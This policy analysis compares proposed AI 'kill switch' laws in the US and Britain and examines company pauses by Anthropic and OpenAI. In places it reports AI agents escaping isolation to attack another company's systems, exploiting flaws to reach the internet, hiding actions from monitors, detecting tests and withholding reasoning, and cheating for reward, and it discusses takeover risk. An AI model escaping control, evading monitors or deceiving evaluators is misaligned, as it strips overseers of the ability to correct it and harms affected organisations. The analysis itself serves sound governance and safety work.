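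OpenAI's own ability to stop its agents would have been more useful than a shutdown order, but only if the company had noticed what they were doing. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, OpenAI missed about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanging 70,000 messages and files over several days. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model, but would not directly require them to watch for behaviour that would justify stopping it.

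Another American proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to filling this gap. Announced in September by two other members of the House, it would have the government's standards agency write guidelines on how to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the agents' builder on 11 July, OpenAI could have switched them off that day, even without an order.

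### Did the attack happen during a test?

Even an order issued promptly might have been open to challenge, because all four kinds of incident have to take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI said the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation" of the models' hacking skills, according to a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

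The government could reasonably answer that the exemption stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the test was still going on because, according to Nairametrics, the agents reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI could add that it had told the models to hack, and that they had not pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took a similar view in Reason, describing a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it".

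The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better. OpenAI would have had to obey the order while it argued, so the ambiguity would not have delayed a shutdown. But the ambiguity could still make officials hesitate to issue an order that a court might overturn.

The bill's text also leaves unclear whether it covers unreleased models. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would leave out the unreleased model. However, while a company has to sell a large system to fall under the bill, the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of developing it. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of the models it sells and then have to be able to shut down its unreleased ones too.

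Some exemption for testing is sensible. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests so that they can correct it before release, and if every such result could lead to a shutdown order, the companies that tested most thoroughly would be the most likely to receive one. A better exemption would cover whatever a model does inside the test environment and end as soon as the model affects anyone else's systems. This would protect honest testing, and the shutdown power would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack.

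### The British amendments

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government's plan to protect essential services from cyberattacks, to include a power to shut down dangerous data centres. In a debate on 2 June, he told MPs that data centres were now part of Britain's critical infrastructure, but "there is no big red button" for shutting one down (Sobel, 2026, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*). The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the proposal. Eleven other MPs backed it, including Labour members, Conservatives and one from Plaid Cymru.

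Sobel's new clause 12 (NC12) would have allowed ministers to create "last-resort powers" by regulation. A Secretary of State could then have ordered the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during an emergency. Under the UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), an emergency exists when the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

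Unlike the American bill, this definition clearly covers people who use AI to attack, as well as AI that acts by itself. A minister could also act once the compromise has happened, without waiting for the catastrophe.

An emergency under NC12 has to involve a system that a substantial number of people in Britain or providers of essential services can already use, so a secret project with no outside users would not qualify. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive and a supporter of the amendment, argued that it would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. NC12 mentions superintelligence only as a topic for the regular reports that ministers would have to give Parliament.

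NC12's best feature is that it would make data centres prepare for a shutdown. They would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. An operator might learn from a drill that a hospital depends on the data centre, or that it cannot switch off one customer without switching off the rest. Anthropic had a similar problem with its foreign users in June. The secure channel would also make it harder for an attacker to shut down a healthy system with a forged order.

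Within seven days of a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and take steps to arrange a debate. The data centre could reopen only after it had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another.

NC12 would also let operators go to the High Court, which could cancel the minister's requirements or order compensation. But this right applies to the minister's enforcement powers, such as closing premises when an operator seems to have neglected its preparations, and does not clearly extend to the shutdown order itself. An operator could presumably challenge that order through ordinary judicial review. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible and could then go to court, but the clause provides only for a written explanation of action the minister has already taken.

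The House of Commons debated NC12 along with many other amendments on 16 June, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the US order as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Another amendment would have required Britain's cyber incident team to share details of AI incidents with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the American bill.

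The cyber security bill reached the House of Lords without NC12, so Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version of the clause there. His version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would apply to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale as well as to data centres. Those companies would have to hold drills too, and anyone who broke the rules on preparation could go to prison for up to two years.

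### The British government's refusal

Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes its statement that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government argued that companies were responsible for making their products safe and pointed to the work of its AI Security Institute.

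According to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's article *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo understood the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. He thought a switch in one country would be largely ineffective unless AI companies and the operators of the wider infrastructure took part.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones had called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. He also argued that ministers had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. Supporters can therefore reply that the switch is meant to protect Britain from AI running on British machines, and that it is worth having even if it can't control AI everywhere, just as a country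 benefits from being able to close its own airports while planes keep flying abroad.

Each argument holds for a different kind of emergency. If an AI attacked British hospitals from a data centre in Britain, a minister could stop it by having the data centre shut down. If it attacked from the United States, shutting down British data centres would not stop it and might take some of the hospitals' own systems offline. Clement-Jones's version would let ministers give orders to companies abroad whose AI many people in Britain use, but an American company might respond by cutting off its British customers while the system kept running elsewhere. How useful the switch would be therefore depends on how much dangerous AI runs in Britain, and the government's statement included no estimate of that.

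TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by a software company executive, raises a different objection. It argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. It also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented recent incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems because someone had misconfigured a test. It recommends that organisations find out which accounts and networks each agent can reach, and be able to revoke that access separately. This is good advice for most incidents, but it depends on the organisation still having control. A government would need a last-resort power for cases where those measures had failed.

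The government then sought different powers over AI companies. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the same bill to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused.

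Smith objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and that Parliament would have little time to examine it. Britain also depends on foreign models, and regulation may delay its access to them. She cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. But inspection and testing could find problems before an attack, whereas a shutdown power would help only once officials knew what to shut down. The Hugging Face attack suggests that Britain needs the information from inspection and testing at least as much as it needs a shutdown power.

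### China's emergency framework

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, China is extending the four phases of its general emergency system (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to AI. In 2025 officials were still developing concrete mechanisms for the first two. The paper suggests borrowing from the safety policies of frontier AI developers, which require testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and set precautions in advance for each level of risk. The American bill is mostly about response, and the British clauses add some preparation and recovery, but the Hugging Face attack exposed failures of prevention and warning. A four-phase plan makes such gaps easier to see, though someone still has to decide who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

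### Comparing the American and British designs

The American bill and Clement-Jones's clause differ in ways that affect how often officials would use the power and how easily they could abuse it.

| | H.R. 9917 | Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm needed | None, for three of the four incidents | Catastrophic risk |
| Mildest listed action | Suspend one account or pattern of use | Shut down an AI system |
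| Report to legislators | No deadline | Within seven days |
| Drills | None | Regular |
| Conditions for restarting | None | Incident report and preventive measures |
| Compensation | None | High Court may order it in some cases |
| Heaviest penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The American trigger would produce more false alarms than the British one, because an AI can conceal something or pursue an unintended goal without endangering anyone. But an American official could respond with a much milder measure. In an invented example, an AI attack would do 20 units of harm, and either of two measures would stop it. Shutting down the data centre would do 10 units of harm to its other customers, while suspending the attacker's accounts would do 0.2. By the threshold rule, the shutdown is worthwhile only if officials are more than 50% sure that the attack is real,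 but suspending the accounts is worthwhile if they are more than 1% sure. A good law would combine the American range of measures with the British requirement of catastrophic risk for a full shutdown.

The American bill has weaker safeguards against abuse than the British proposal. The Next Web points out that it would give the shutdown power to an administration that had already blacklisted Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left". A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find one of the four incidents covered by the bill somewhere in its products. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown over something trivial, but a court might take weeks to enforce it. The company's evidence would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether the incident was serious.

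Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because it could have threatened free speech and created a single point of failure. Thierer has the same worry about AI and considers a government switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abuses it. The comparison is fair for shutting down a service that millions of people use to find information and write, but weaker for an order to suspend a few accounts or to stop an unreleased model that has broken into another company.

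Congress could reduce the danger by, for example, making an order expire after 14 days unless a court renewed it. The government could still act in one evening, but it could not keep a company offline for months simply by declining to answer.

Foreign customers also have something to fear. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that the US Secretary of State had told diplomats to play down foreign fears of an American kill switch over AI. ITPro cites a survey by the technology company Proton in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to cloud services. Proton competes with large American providers, so it has an interest in the result. Still, such fears could push more customers towards suppliers outside the United States, as the June suspension did.

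Supporters of the American bill expect a switch to speed up deployment. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their agents will release them sooner and use them for riskier work. He meant this as praise, but he was also describing moral hazard. If a switch halved the harm from each incident, and companies responded by taking on work that made incidents twice as common, people would be no safer, and they would be worse off than without the switch if it then failed.

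Thierer fears what he calls a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to be safer. This is most likely if the standard is easy to meet. A company could satisfy the American rules by showing that it can turn off its servers, which is little evidence of whether its models are likely to misbehave.

Fear of a shutdown could have the opposite effect, because losing its best model for a month would cost a company a lot of money. But how a company tries to avoid an order depends on what triggers one. The 15-day reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that does not. The exemption for structured testing also gives companies a reason to describe risky early uses as tests. The bill partly offsets this by making fines depend in part on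 good faith and voluntary disclosure, but prompt reporting does not protect a company from a shutdown order.

Britain's drills seem more likely to make companies careful, since they regularly force engineers to work out what their systems are connected to. They could also become a routine that nobody takes seriously. No government has held a power like this for long enough to show which effect is stronger.

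### Where the proposals stand

The American bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants the House to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If Congress does not pass it by then, he will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger in January, because House Democrats will control the chamber's agenda and have elected him to their fourth-highest post. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could address some of the gaps in this one.

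The FRONTIER Act is also still a proposal. Its sponsors originally wanted it to stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas. On 19 November one of them, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but the full text was still unpublished a week later. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

In Britain, the last-resort power has little chance of becoming law because the government opposes it. Parliament had not yet voted on it in mid-September, but TechRadar later described the proposal as "gone". By late October the cyber security bill had reached its last important stage for amendments, and the government's own clause on inspecting and testing AI companies was due for debate on 26 October. Ministers would still need to consult the industry and make further regulations before the new AI measures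 took full effect.

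## Companies that hold back models or pause training alone

A company does not need a new law to switch off its own models, keep them from the public or stop training them. If its rivals don't do the same, it is acting unilaterally, but most of the harm falls on the company itself, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's data centre mostly harms others. The company's rivals may take its customers and build the model it decided not to build.

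Restraint works only if every company that could do the harm holds back. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, if one of the five actors were certain to hold back, the chance of the harmful action would fall only from 58% to 50%.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic held a pause in reserve, and committed in writing to use it if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

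Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Under the second version of its policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

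Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic's duty to delay a "highly capable" model depends on its rivals. A highly capable model is roughly one that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of a large, top research team in a field such as weapons development or AI.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
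|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Anything else | No promise to delay, but an effort to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost no more |

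The last row includes a close race in which at least one developer is careless, which is probably when a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and the commitment does not specify how many months ahead it must be.

A company is also under pressure when its lead is running out. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic with a two-month lead and a model it cannot show to be safe. The company delays as the policy requires, and loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day. In the story, it probably tries the cheapest fixes first instead of stopping its training runs immediately.

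### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

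Suppose a careful company is six months from being able to build a dangerous model, and a careless rival is nine months away. If the careful company delays by six weeks, the first such model arrives six weeks later than it otherwise would. If it delays by six months, the first one arrives only three months later, and the careless rival builds it.

The rival would have built its model in month nine anyway. The longer delay makes the world less safe only if the careful company would have used its lead to reduce the danger from others, for example by developing safeguards that the rival then adopted. Anthropic believes it can do this, but its chief executive, Amodei (2026), admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anyone who thinks this acceleration adds more danger than Anthropic's lead removes has little reason to want Anthropic to keep that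 lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

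Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model past a danger threshold, because doing so could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. The promise had made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments and rivals. If Anthropic instead admitted in a report that the risk was too high but defended releasing the model anyway, that would not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and some might now weaken theirs.

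Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the new version. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it was better for the company to say so than to keep the promise and rely on the exception. But they note that the new system still depends largely on Anthropic's reports about itself.

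In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) takes significant responsibility for the change. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepts that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong comments on the post, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy in those terms, and argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

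Karnofsky replied that he had expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally and had always hoped conditional promises would lead to regulation rather than voluntary pauses. The written exceptions partly support him, but Anthropic rewrote the promise instead of invoking an exception. It did so while saying that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen".

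The damage may extend to other companies' promises. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

A conditional promise is easier to rely on if outsiders can tell when its condition is met and can enforce it. Under its earlier promise, Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the promise still applied when it did. Its new promises also depend on rivals, so Anthropic needs good information about models that other companies are keeping secret.

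Promises to pause only if rivals do can also leave every company waiting for the others. If two companies each make this promise, both keep their word even if neither pauses. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause jointly. The newsletter Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept," arguing that one of the rivals never would.

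Anthropic gave up its obligation to pause development, but on 2 April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

### Powerful models for a chosen few

A company can also finish a model and limit who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Tech Trenches quotes a later post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

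OpenAI also held back the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

These restrictions are closer to early use than to a reserve, because they apply before any emergency and the chosen organisations start using the model immediately. If Anthropic had kept Mythos unused until a major cyberattack, defenders would have had little time to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Limited access is meant to give them a head start, which lasts until a rival releases a comparable model or people who would misuse this one gain access to it.

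The companies chose the first recipients themselves, but the US government gained a say over later models during the June suspension. A company can choose quickly and knows what its model can do, but it has a commercial reason to favour large customers. A government may give more weight to hospitals and power grids, but mostly to those in its own country. Neither has much reason to consider a small foreign software project that thousands of other systems depend on.

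Giving the model to more organisations protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one will is about 10% with ten organisations and 39% with fifty. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A company that plans to restrict a model for months may therefore have much less time before outsiders get access.

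### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its training twice after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, Axios reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deploying the company's latest models. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.) According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

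The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's findings that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

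OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models after it repaired the flaws and blocked internet access. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Of the cases so far, the September pause is probably the closest to a company using a reserve intervention on itself. OpenAI paused in response to a specific incident, looked for related problems, and restarted after making repairs. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what would be enough to start again. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness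 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The pause lasted eleven days, which is short compared with a lead of several months, though the security work probably also took researchers away from other projects. A company that is short of chips may be able to make up some of the loss by using the chips freed by a pause to serve customers. Earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity.

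OpenAI would have preferred to pause together with other developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting at least nine days before the second pause. He could not assume that they would agree. OpenAI later complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

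### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

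Anthropic will extend the delay past January if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety. It is continuing smaller internal experiments, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*. Anthropic also kept releasing models it had already trained, so customers may not notice the delay until well into 2027, if at all.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

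Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so the delay alone should not let a Chinese developer overtake Anthropic. An American rival is more likely to benefit from it.

Amodei still opposes a general pause in AI development because he thinks it would be infeasible, could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would postpone great benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise when it can no longer build AI safely, and then to stop. This promise is even less specific about what would trigger a stop than the one Anthropic dropped in February.

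Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers may still use it for safety, alignment and security work once they consider it safe for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build its successor. Amodei presents it as a first step towards a legal speed limit.

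Waiting two weeks to use a new model delays research only modestly, because researchers can keep using the previous one. If the new model would let them work 30% faster, they fall behind by 4.2 days' work at the old pace, which they can make up in about three days with the new model. If it would double their speed, the wait sets them back a week. The wait therefore slows research more when AI is contributing more to it, as a safeguard against runaway progress should. But if an AI could do a year's research in a month, two weeks might be too little time to understand it.

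### Can anyone outside the company check?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Outsiders did not see the original schedule and will not see training begin, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough. Outsiders cannot verify the 14-day wait either, and Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The two can overlap, since a better method for supervising an AI might also make it more useful. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

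The newsletter gives one reason to believe that Anthropic postponed something. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and listed this among its risks. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences. But the filing does not show how firm the November date had been or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start.

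Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. This is poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing because, as the newsletter acknowledges, index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise is more persuasive as evidence about motive, since a newly listed company can gain from looking responsible, and delaying a model that no customer has seen is a relatively easy way to do so.

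Verification matters most when a company that pauses training wants others to do the same. A rival that suspects the pause is fake has a reason to keep training, and a company that expects this suspicion has less reason to pause. Satellite images would not show whether training had stopped, since a data centre may look equally busy whether it is training a model or serving customers.

The companies have responded with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone in September, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others to copy it. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by postponing a model, so OpenAI's commitment is little evidence of whether rivals would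 match a delay.

Evaluators can learn things that outsiders cannot. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi writes that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

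Checking a pause should require less access than judging whether a model is safe. An evaluator could use computing logs to confirm that a large training run had not started, and publish the date without revealing how the model works. To check the 14-day wait, the evaluator would have to see which projects used the new model and examine a sample of those Anthropic had classed as safety research. Rivals would also need to trust the evaluator, which would be easier if Anthropic could not end the arrangement or remove findings from the report.

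## Whether to slow down now or save the pause for later

If one developer paused alone, a rival would soon overtake it, even if outsiders could verify the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a rival six months behind, and the rival overtakes after about 12 months. That figure is mostly an assumption, since the rival's catch-up time is an input to the model, but it matches a rough estimate by the AI Futures Project. A pause by agreement could last longer, though governments might lose patience with it. Anyone who expects only a limited pause has to decide when it would do the most good.

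### Why wait, and why not

More capable models can do more harm, so a month of extra safety work may prevent more harm later than it would now. Researchers might also learn more from a later month of work, because they could study the systems people are worried about instead of guessing from weaker ones, and they could use better AI to help them. They would also have more computing power. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a developer's computing power quadruples every year, so a month of safety research next year could use four times as much as a month now.

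The argument against waiting is that the pause might come too late or never come. By then, an AI might have spread beyond anyone's control, or companies and governments might have too much money at stake to stop. Current models are also useful to study. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

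Later models may even be harder to study. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote out much less of that reasoning. Researchers will learn more by waiting for a more dangerous model only if its behaviour in tests still predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

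Gan's model divides the danger into two parts. "State hazard" comes from having an AI model of a given capability in the world, and it adds up every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a more capable model, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. Safety research done early protects people from every later model, while a late pause can't reduce the danger that came before it. But later research may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date.

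Gan takes the scenario's main numbers from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's monthly limit of about 1% allows. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving of the danger would take 2.9 months, so getting under the limit would take about 17 months.

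In one of Gan's plans, the developer does safety research first and then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed. Because computing power keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for that development, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

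That result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is less than 57% of the one Gan uses, no plan that delays development by a year or less can stay under the limit. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what the choice depends on than for making the choice.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the world can pause for six months in total. Each month cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if used now or by 2 points if used later, but a later pause has only a 20% chance of succeeding. Using all six months now cuts the risk by 3 points. Saving them all cuts it by an average of 6 × 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 points, even though each later month cuts the risk four times as much if the pause succeeds.

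Pausing for two months now might make a later pause more likely, because governments could use the time to agree on rules and test ways of checking compliance. If the chance of a later pause rose to 50%, the first two months would cut the risk by 1 point and the remaining four months would cut it by an expected 4 points, for a total of 5.

| Plan | Chance that the later pause succeeds | Average cut in risk |
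|---|---|---|
| Save all six months | 20% | 2.4 points |
| Use all six now | – | 3 points |
| Two now, four later, with no effect on the odds | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Two now, four later, and the early pause helps | 50% | 5 points |
| Two now, four later, and the early pause backfires | 10% | 1.8 points |

Saving the whole pause for later is better than using it all now only if the later pause has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. Splitting the pause can be the best plan or the worst, depending on how the early part changes the later part's chance of succeeding. The early part could lower that chance if it produced no visible results and opponents dismissed it as a false alarm.

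### Slowing down until the brakes work

Paul Christiano argued for early action in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgements, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are pursuing their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he stresses that any such number is subjective.

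Christiano's argument starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial. He expects progress to speed up greatly within a year or two as AI automates AI research, which would leave less time to find better fixes.

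Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, says Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down again later "when it counts". This is a reason to split the pause in the example. An early slowdown that did little to make models safer would still be worthwhile if it made a later pause much more likely.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that the United States needs to prepare to slow AI down, but they do not think it has to slow down yet. They want the government to set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If research passed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest work. Fist and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, but they warn that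 it will be impossible unless the government prepares now. Their recommendations include giving the government more information about automated research and developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other.

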